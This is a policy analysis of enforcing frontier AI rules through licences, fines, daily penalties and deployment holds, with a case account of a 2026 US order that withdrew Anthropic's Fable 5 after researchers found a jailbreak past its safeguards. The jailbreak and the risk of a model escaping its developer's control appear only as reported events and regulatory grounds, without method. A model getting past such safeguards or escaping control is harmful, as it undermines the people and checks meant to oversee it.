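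In the United States, the Constitution is likely to slow the more severe steps. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares an AI licence with the driving licence in *Bell v. Burson*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they deposited money to cover possible claims, without first holding a hearing on who was at fault. The Court ruled against Georgia, so a court might likewise require a hearing on an AI developer's fault before the government ends its licence. According to the paper, courts would probably allow an exception in an emergency because an uncontrollable model could be so dangerous. That seems likely if a model is already causing damage, but a judge may be harder to persuade if the damage is only predicted. Developers could also argue that requiring a licence to release a model restricts free speech.

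A licence can also expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out a very large training run only with a current digital licence. If the developer had broken a rule, the authority could decline to issue the next one. The developer would then have to persuade the authority to renew the licence, whereas revocation requires the authority to act against the developer. Expiry dates are most useful for permission to train, because nobody yet depends on an unfinished model. Letting the licence lapse for a service with millions of users would hurt them as much as revoking it.

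### The main proposals

Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. A development licence could require the company to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each training run. They saw precedents in experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and in American laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which must register and accept inspections. In 2023 they thought licensing might be excessive for the models that existed then, and that governments should first invest in standards and expertise.

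Wills proposes banning large training runs by unsupervised companies. The main condition for permission would be accepting supervision, and the supervisor would set most of the other conditions. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on his work, notes that he would also let supervisors prohibit or undo a deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes enforcing a similar rule by allowing the latest AI chips to be sold only to companies that take part in the scheme.

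*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for a run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting systems down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if what they built did not make the model significantly more capable.

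The compute threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second is low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, reach it. A data centre at the limit would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A low limit makes it harder for a developer to avoid the licence requirement by spreading a run over many small sites, but the regulator would have to license a very large number of operators.

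In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main risks, but that these are now clear enough to regulate. Outside evaluators would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release on those grounds only, with safeguards against political favouritism. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, a developer that broke the rules would face civil penalties linked to its global revenue, and the penalties would rise for repeat breaches.

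Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft federal bill with a much narrower power to block models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the early private draft, reports that only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research is no longer a ground for blocking one. A finding that managers ignore their safety team would fall well short of this test. The comparison with aviation is also rather loose, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, whereas under the draft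 bill a model goes ahead unless the government persuades a judge to stop it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a different design in July 2026. The supervisor proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under a federal agency. At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the new body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identified this as the main disagreement between Hassabis and Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block a release from the first day. Hassabis's design may have had more influence on the government. Nguyen,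 Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that three days after he published, the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed something closer to a bank's licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a charter that every AI company would need to operate and would have to renew every ten years. Executives would certify each quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with the rules. Because the charter covers the whole company, it suits cases where the weakness is in the company's culture. But Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a vote in Congress is too slow and too political to be a useful step in supervision. Her proposal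 is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and Tam notes in *United States*, a November 2026 survey of American frontier AI rules, that none of the mandatory federal proposals has become law.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment, and possibly development | A government authority | Publicity, fines, loss of the licence |
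| Wills | Training above a compute threshold | Supervisors with wide discretion | Guidance, delay or changes to the system, and revocation in extreme cases |
| ControlAI | Large training runs, data centres, and applications of licensed models | An independent national regulator | Loss of licences, deletion of systems, prosecution |
| Amodei | Nothing in advance, but the government can block a model after compulsory tests | A federal agency (in the draft bill, a judge at the Commerce Department's request) | Civil penalties linked to global revenue |
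| Hassabis | Release in the United States, after a voluntary period | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A model that fails stays off the US market; he names no other penalty |
| Jayapal's charter | Operating as an AI company, and releasing high-risk systems | Congress for the largest companies, a new authority for the rest | Perjury charges for false certificates |

### Vague standards and protected incumbents

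A licence needs a clear standard for keeping it. Lorica (2026), a sceptic of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough. He also doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on self-improving AI without first defining it, since a developer might only be using a coding agent to improve part of its training process. ControlAI, for example, proposes forbidding AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems, and a company that broke the ban could lose its licences. But Amodei says that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so on a literal reading nearly every frontier developer would be in breach on the first day. A regulator could not revoke all their licences, so it would have to choose which breaches to overlook.

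A government that publishes no standard may still regulate developers. The advocacy group ARI says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, and critics of the order on Anthropic's Fable 5 model called it licensing by other means. Even a statute with imperfect conditions would give a developer terms it could hold the government to in court.

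Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. If meeting the conditions costs $50 million a year, that is 5% of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion, but only 0.1% for one that spends $50 billion. Anderljung and colleagues wanted subsidies for smaller organisations for this reason. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) exempts them instead. Its rules cover a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company could therefore train a dangerous model without being covered by the rules.

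The incumbents may also influence the tests. Hassabis's proposed standards body would at first consult the leading laboratories when developing tests, and only later write its own without the laboratories. Its board would include independent experts and open-source developers, which should help, but the big companies would still pay for most of the body's work. Conditions that respond to a weakness in one company carry less of this risk than rules for everyone, since a well-run newcomer would not have to meet them.

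### Three sample conditions

The supervisor could attach the following conditions to the licence of the developer whose managers ignore its safety team. The figures are illustrative, and a supervisor would set the actual ones after studying the company's records.

1. Answering safety warnings. This condition applies if managers leave three or more written warnings from the safety team unanswered for over 14 days within six months. The developer may then not release a new model, or put it to wide internal use, until the head of safety agrees in writing or the board sends the supervisor its reasons for going ahead anyway. The supervisor lifts the condition after two consecutive quarters in which managers answered every warning within 14 days, provided that an independent reviewer has interviewed the safety staff and found that nobody discouraged them from writing warnings.

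2. Finishing tests before deployment. This condition applies if the developer deploys a model, in public or internally, before completing every test in its own safety plan. It must then send the supervisor complete results 30 days before its next deployment. If it does so, the wait before the following deployment falls to 15 days, and if it complies again the condition ends. A missing test puts the wait back to 30 days.

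3. Repairing known faults. This condition applies if more than 10% of the serious faults that staff or outside testers have found are still open 60 days after the deadline for repairing them. The developer may then not give its models new ways to act without a person's approval, such as making payments or changing other companies' computer systems. Existing functions continue. The supervisor lifts the condition when the overdue share has stayed below 2% for 90 days and an independent reviewer has retested 30 randomly chosen repairs without finding a failure.

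All three measure how the company manages risk, not how dangerous its models are. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, financial supervisors also mainly assess whether a firm's process for managing risk is adequate, and look into the risks themselves when a question is especially important or the firm's answers seem misleading. Measuring risk management avoids much of the argument about what "safe enough" means, because a court can count unanswered warnings and missing tests.

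Companies learn to improve whatever a supervisor counts, even if nothing else improves. Managers could meet the condition on warnings by making it unpleasant for staff to write them, which is why the reviewer has to interview staff. A developer could meet the condition on tests by removing the hardest ones from its safety plan, so the supervisor should have to approve any change to the plan while the condition lasts.

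The size of the reviewer's sample also matters. A developer that had repaired only 90% of the faults it claimed to have fixed would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of passing all 30 random retests, but about a 35% chance of passing all ten if the sample were that small. An honest developer that had repaired 99% of its faults would pass all 30 only about 74% of the time, so it should be able to ask for a new sample after a short interval.

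The conditions also differ in cost. Answering warnings is nearly free for a company that intends to do it, but the wait before deployment is expensive. At the rate of $400 million a month used earlier for a delayed release, a developer would lose $400 million on the first deployment and $200 million on the second. This is a large sum even for a rich company. The supervisor could shorten or lengthen the wait by a few days at a time, but it could not give back the lost month if it had made a mistake, so the developer should be able to challenge the facts quickly.

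### Why supervisors rarely revoke the licence of a large developer

A supervisor will usually back down from revoking a developer's licence because doing so would harm the developer's customers. A company that has built a frontier model into its work may need months to test a replacement, and if millions of users moved to the remaining developers at once, those developers might not have enough chips to serve them. A developer with more customers therefore has less reason to worry about losing its licence.

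A condition on the next model, or a limit on new functions, is more believable because existing customers keep the service they use today.

Licensing activities separately can also make the threat of severe sanctions more credible. Under ControlAI's system, a developer could lose its training licence while people kept using applications built on its existing models. The company would lose its future products, a serious threat in a fast-moving industry, with little short-term harm to the public. A regulator could not do this with a single company-wide charter unless the law divided it into separate permissions.

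The threat of full revocation is still believable against a small developer, or one whose customers can easily switch. It may also become believable against a large developer that has defied the supervisor for years. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions to stop. Full revocation is also useful when the danger lies in a model that people are already using, because conditions on future models don't address it.

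Even a narrow licence condition, such as a 30-day wait before releasing a model, is not credible if the only sanction for breaching it is a revocation that nobody expects. The law should let the supervisor order the withdrawal of a model released early, lengthen the developer's wait for the next one, and charge a penalty for each day the breach continues.

### Developers and models beyond the state's reach

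A government can require a licence for training only where it has authority over the developer or its computers, but it can control its own market more easily. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run. A foreign company that wants American customers would have to comply, and few frontier developers could afford to give up a market of that size. Smaller countries have less leverage. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government has proposed a clause giving it wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Britain could shut a developer that refused out of its market, but this would hurt British users more than the developer.

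Open models are harder to control. A developer that gives a model away has no sales to lose, and once people have copied the model, no condition on the developer's licence can recall the copies. The supervisor could still put duties on cloud companies that run such models for others, as ControlAI's compute licence might allow. It could do little about people who run copies on their own machines, so any condition meant to protect the public from an open model has to apply before its release.

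The choice of threshold also affects which models need a licence. With a limit in FLOP, a developer knows in advance whether it needs one, but Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. Hassabis would instead define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests, which would cover a capable model however little computing power was used to train it. But those tests can be run only once there is a model to test, so they cannot determine who needs permission to start training. A law that licenses both training and release would probably need a compute threshold for training and a capability threshold for release.

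## Fines and daily penalties

Most safety laws for frontier AI rely on financial penalties. A fine punishes a breach that has already happened, whereas a company can avoid a periodic penalty payment, or daily penalty, by fixing the problem before the deadline. Disgorgement makes a company hand over whatever it gained by breaking the rules.

The developer in the earlier examples gains $400 million by releasing a model a month early and has a 30% chance of being punished. If the only sanction is disgorgement, it expects to lose $120 million and keep $280 million, so it releases early. To deter it, the supervisor would have to add a fine of more than $933 million. A daily penalty that starts only after a formal order would not reduce the gain from the first month, but it could make a second month expensive.

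Disgorgement also requires someone to calculate the gain. Many developers spend more than they earn, so they may have no profit to give up, and a head start may not increase sales for years. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and wants a judge to make the company give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the attack at the centre of the case happened during internal testing, which brought in no sales.

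### What the laws allow

The EU has the highest ceiling in force. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to companies that intentionally or negligently break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, withhold or falsify information, refuse evaluators access to a model, or ignore a measure the Commission has requested. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for withheld information and refused access, but the official text of Article 101 applies 3% to all four grounds.

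Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that only the Commission enforces these rules. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, so a fine by December would have been very quick. Christoph points out that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, led to no fines in their first year. The first fine under that law, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after the Commission opened the case.

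American state laws set much lower maximum fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalizes large developers that fail to publish required documents, make false statements, fail to report incidents, or break their own safety frameworks, which are the plans each must write for managing catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the state's attorney general can sue for. A developer whose managers ignore the safety team would break the framework provision only if its framework had promised that they would heed the team. This gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

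New York's RAISE Act covers the same failures. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet paid a penalty under it. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures.

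Both states started with higher maximum fines. California's legislators cut theirs from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's ceilings were $10 million and $30 million until a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by September the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the penalty caps in all three state laws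 between $1 million and $3 million.

Rep. Lori Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, wrote the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced in July, it would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, the same rate as their 2026 discussion draft. A large developer that trains or runs a frontier model without registering would pay $10,000 a day. The fine for defying an emergency order about an imminent catastrophe would rise to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and wilful defiance would be a crime. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, gives the maximum sentence as ten years in prison.

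The bill has not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
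| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Between $1 million and $3 million | Passed by the legislature; counted among state laws by September |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | A bill, being rewritten |

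California has the only American frontier AI law that has been in force all year, SB 53, but its attorney general seems to prefer older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the November suit is based on public nuisance and unfair competition, not SB 53. The remedies under the older laws may be one reason, since SB 53's penalty clause allows at most $1 million per violation and no surrender of profits.

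### Eleven days, or eight minutes

In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day. At that rate, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue. New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals 24 minutes of revenue, and California's $1 million equals about eight minutes. The federal bill's $10,000 a day for operating without registering equals five seconds of revenue.

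California's cut in its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million made little difference to a company of this size, which takes in $10 million in 81 minutes. The cut matters more for smaller companies. A developer just above the state's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue needs more than 17 hours to take in $1 million. But most of the companies with the most powerful models are much bigger than that.

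Daily penalties can still be smaller than the gain from breaking the rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier federal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. A full year of that penalty comes to $365 million, or 0.56% of annual revenue for a company earning $65 billion. The developer in the example gains $400 million from a one-month head start. The FRONTIER Act's penalty could add up faster because it applies to each violation, but the attorney general would need to prove 14 separate violations a day to take away a month's gain.

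How a court counts violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is a hundredth of California's maximum. But if a court counted each affected user as a violation, the penalties for 195,000 users could reach $1.95 billion. A court is more likely to count a developer's failure to report one incident as one violation, however many people the incident endangered.

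The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover is the only one here that rises with the size of the company, but it lags behind growth because it is based on last year's turnover. If a company now earns g times as much as it did last year, 3% of last year's turnover equals about 11 ÷ g days of current revenue. The table applies this to a company with a current run rate of $65 billion.

| Current revenue compared with last year's | Maximum EU fine | Days of current revenue |
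|---|---|---|
| The same | $1.95 billion | 11 |
| Twice as high | $975 million | 5.5 |
| Four times as high | $488 million | 2.7 |
| Eight times as high | $244 million | 1.4 |

Becker's condition requires a fine of at least $1.33 billion to deter the early release. The EU could impose that on a company whose revenue was steady, but not on one whose revenue had doubled. A slow case would partly correct for this. EU competition law caps fines using turnover from the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. If courts read Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, a case that ran from 2026 to 2028 would use 2027 turnover, though the developer would have retired the model by then.

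Turnover is also a poor measure of danger. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the 3% applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group, and Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent, could be fined more than €9 billion. Most of that exposure comes from advertising revenue. A start-up with an equally dangerous model and no sales could be fined at most €15 million.

A fine that is too low can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at Israeli day-care centres. When the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, about twice as many parents came late. They continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because they had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. AI companies may respond differently from parents, but their finance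 departments are much more used to treating a penalty as a price.

### What large fines have achieved

The best-known American fine on a technology company is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay in July 2019. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order. The fine was about 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year, three times what the EU's AI Act would allow. Facebook's share price rose by nearly 2% when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the settlement.

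The rise does not prove that the fine did no harm, because Facebook had already told investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, and they may have been relieved that the uncertainty was over. But it is hard to argue that the amount frightened them. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement as too weak. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of also failing to comply fully with the new privacy order.

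EU fines on technology companies have been large and slow. The Commission began investigating how Google displayed shopping results in 2010 and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android phone software, which the EU's General Court, where such appeals start, reduced to about €4.1 billion. In 2019 the Commission fined Google another €1.49 billion over search advertising, and the General Court annulled that fine. About four-fifths of the three fines' total value survived the General Court, close to the 75% assumed in the earlier example.

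Companies appealing an EU fine can give a bank guarantee instead of paying, so years may pass before the fine costs them much cash. Penalties under the American laws may not come much faster, because an attorney general has to go to court to collect them. The American government has also threatened to retaliate over EU fines, which may make the Commission more reluctant to impose them.

Research on other industries gives some reason to expect more from fines. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, found that one additional fine for water pollution at American pulp and paper mills cut violations in the same state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. But regulators had regular measurements of what each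 mill discharged, and a mill gained little by polluting compared with what an AI developer might gain by releasing a model first.

The evidence on corporate crime as a whole is weaker. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies and found little consistent effect from punishment alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, worked better.

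### Penalties that grow by the day

A daily penalty avoids some of the problems with fines because it puts pressure on a company while the breach continues. If the rate is too low, however, the company can let the breach continue, as the EU's case against Microsoft shows. In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. The Commission considered the information inadequate and charged €1.5 million a day from December 2005 until June 2006, when Microsoft was earning more than $100 million a day. Microsoft did not satisfy the Commission until October 2007, and the daily penalties came to about €1.14 billion after an appeal.

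Apple reacted faster in 2025. The Commission fined it €500 million that April under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large online platforms, and gave it 60 days to let app developers direct customers to offers outside its App Store. After that, it risked periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or roughly $50 million a day. Apple appealed against the decision, but it also announced new terms just before the penalties could begin. The threat of further penalties seems to have led Apple to change its terms, which the fine, about half a day's revenue, probably could not have done alone.

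The ECB may charge a bank up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of a breach, for at most six months, but banks have complied when facing much smaller penalties. The first bank to pay such penalties over climate risk, Spain's ABANCA, owed only €187,650 in November 2025. Crédit Agricole's penalty of €100,000 a day was about a thousandth of its daily revenue, and nearly all the other banks complied without any penalty. The ECB also sets a bank's capital requirement and approves its new directors, so the bank has good reason to cooperate. Most AI developers don't depend on a supervisor for anything, so an AI supervisor would have to rely much more on the size of the penalty.

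Daily penalties for AI developers are small or absent in American law, although daily penalties are common elsewhere. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*, a social media company can owe up to $15,000 per violation for each day that it fails to post its terms of service. At that rate, after 67 days it would owe more than the maximum for a frontier developer's first violation of the RAISE Act. The EU's Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments among the amounts the Commission may have to fix, but it does not set a rate for them or expressly allow them.

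A legislature that wanted a daily penalty for frontier developers would have to settle the following matters.

- **The rate.** The early release in the example is worth $13.3 million a day to the developer. The usual EU maximum of 5% of daily turnover would cost a company with a run rate of $65 billion $8.9 million a day, which is too little. The supervisor could start at 1% and double the rate each week, so that the penalty passed $13.3 million a day in the fourth week. By the end of that week the company would owe about $187 million. The base should be revenue in the latest quarter, so that a fast-growing company does not pay at last year's level.

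- **The cap.** A penalty that keeps doubling soon becomes absurd. Russian courts imposed one on Google for blocking television channels on YouTube, and by 2024 Russian media put the total at about two undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros. No one expects Google to pay it. A cap of perhaps 20% of daily revenue would be severe and still believable.

- **The starting date.** California used to let courts penalise a town for breaking housing law only after it had ignored a court order for at least 60 days. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on Legislation Authorizing Additional Civil Penalties* describes a change that lets penalties run from the day the violation began. This takes away the reward for dragging out a lawsuit, but it can also charge a company for a fault it knew nothing about. For AI, the day the supervisor gives written notice is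 probably a fair compromise, with an earlier date if managers already knew.

- **The end.** The penalty should stop on the day the company makes the repair, even if an independent reviewer needs another month to confirm it. A company should not pay for the reviewer's delay.

Daily penalties suit tasks with a clear end, such as completing missing tests or sending overdue replies to warnings. They are harder to apply to a careless culture, because nobody can say exactly when the culture has been fixed. In that case, the supervisor can attach the penalty to the steps of a repair plan. Fines and daily penalties are also the easiest sanctions to reverse, because a supervisor that turns out to be wrong can refund the money with interest.

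### Scaling fines to the gain, the spending or the person

A legislature could base fines on the company's gain from the breach. American federal criminal law already allows a fine of up to twice the gain or the loss from an offence. A fine of twice the gain deters a company only if the company has at least an even chance of paying it. The developer in the example has a 30% chance, so deterring it would take a fine of more than three times the gain. The main difficulty is still measuring the gain, which a supervisor could make easier by setting a standard value in advance for each day of early release, based on the developer's sales of its previous model.

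A fine could also be based on what the company spends on building AI. This would reach a developer with no sales, and spending may be a better sign than revenue of how hard a company is racing. The FRONTIER Act already defines this spending, because it decides which companies it covers partly by their "AI-related development expenditures", which include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, a fine of 3% would be $900 million. But a legislature should exclude security and evaluation from the base, or a developer that spent more on safety would face a larger fine. It would also have to include spending by partners, since a developer could otherwise move its training costs to a cloud company.

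Fines on individuals can penalize someone who would lose little from a fine on the company. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Similar misconduct would worry an AI supervisor, and the public finding against Staley may have hurt him more than the fine. Florida's suit against OpenAI also names its chief executive, Sam Altman.

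But the founders of AI companies may own shares worth billions and would not notice a fine of £642,000. A fine based on an executive's shares and pay would be harder to ignore. The law would also have to forbid the company and its insurers from reimbursing the executive. Even then, an engineer who expects a personal fine may stop putting concerns in writing, which would deprive the supervisor of records it needs. It therefore makes sense to fine only senior people who approved a breach or punished someone for reporting it, and to spare anyone who raised the problem promptly.

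### What a small fine can still do

Even a fine of eight minutes' revenue can matter if it comes with a public finding that the developer broke the law, because other people can use that finding in their own lawsuits. After the Commission's decision on Google's shopping results, price-comparison sites sued for compensation, and in November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay two of them about €570 million. EU competition law prevents national courts from contradicting the Commission's findings, which made the claims easier to prove. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, but a detailed decision would still help a victim who had no access to the developer's records. A settlement would help much less if the company admitted no facts and none were published.

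A finding against a company can also damage its reputation, depending on whom it harmed. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties by British financial regulators in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). On average, companies lost nearly nine times the penalty in share value, on top of the penalty itself. This extra loss occurred only when a company had wronged its own customers or investors, not when it had harmed outsiders. Many of the worst possible harms from AI would fall on outsiders, so a supervisor should not count on a fall in share value to make up for a small fine. A finding that a developer had misled its customers about safety would probably hurt it more than one about a risk to the public.

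A small fine also puts the breach on record, which can increase the penalty for the next one. In New York, a first violation triples the maximum fine for later ones.

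## Orders to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

A deployment hold is an order to delay, restrict or withdraw a model's release or use. It can take four forms.

- Delay before release: the developer may not offer the model to the public until a set date, or until it meets a condition.
- Restriction: people go on using the model, but only certain users may do so, or the developer switches off certain functions.
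- Withdrawal after release: the developer takes the model away from people who already use it.
- Suspension of internal deployment: the developer's own staff and automated systems stop using the model, whether or not the public has it.

The order should identify the model by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as its name. Otherwise a developer could slightly retrain a forbidden model and release it under another name.

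### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models three days after their release, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called unprecedented. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

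Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Accounts conflict about what happened next, on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to the company says officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

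The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time and took effect at once. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, wherever they lived. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

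Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

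### The evidence and the terms of release

Administration officials believed that the jailbreak gave anyone using Fable 5 access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws and, in one case, had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

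Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a stake in the result, but it named the models and described the test. The government disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic's case is stronger on the public evidence, although officials may have known things they could not publish.

The company's main fix was a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the fix made ordinary use harder. The Atlantic Council summarises the further promises recorded in Lutnick's release letter as detecting security risks, coordinating with the government on future models and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and a share of its computing power for government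 research.

A supervisor can use a hold to extract promises unrelated to the original fault, especially if it did not say at the start what the developer had to repair. In Anthropic's case the fault was a single jailbreak, but one official wanted the model kept offline until the government had strengthened its own systems, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic had no way to meet that condition. Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, had 35 published recommendations to work through before APRA would remove the bank's capital add-on.

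### Whether remote access is an export

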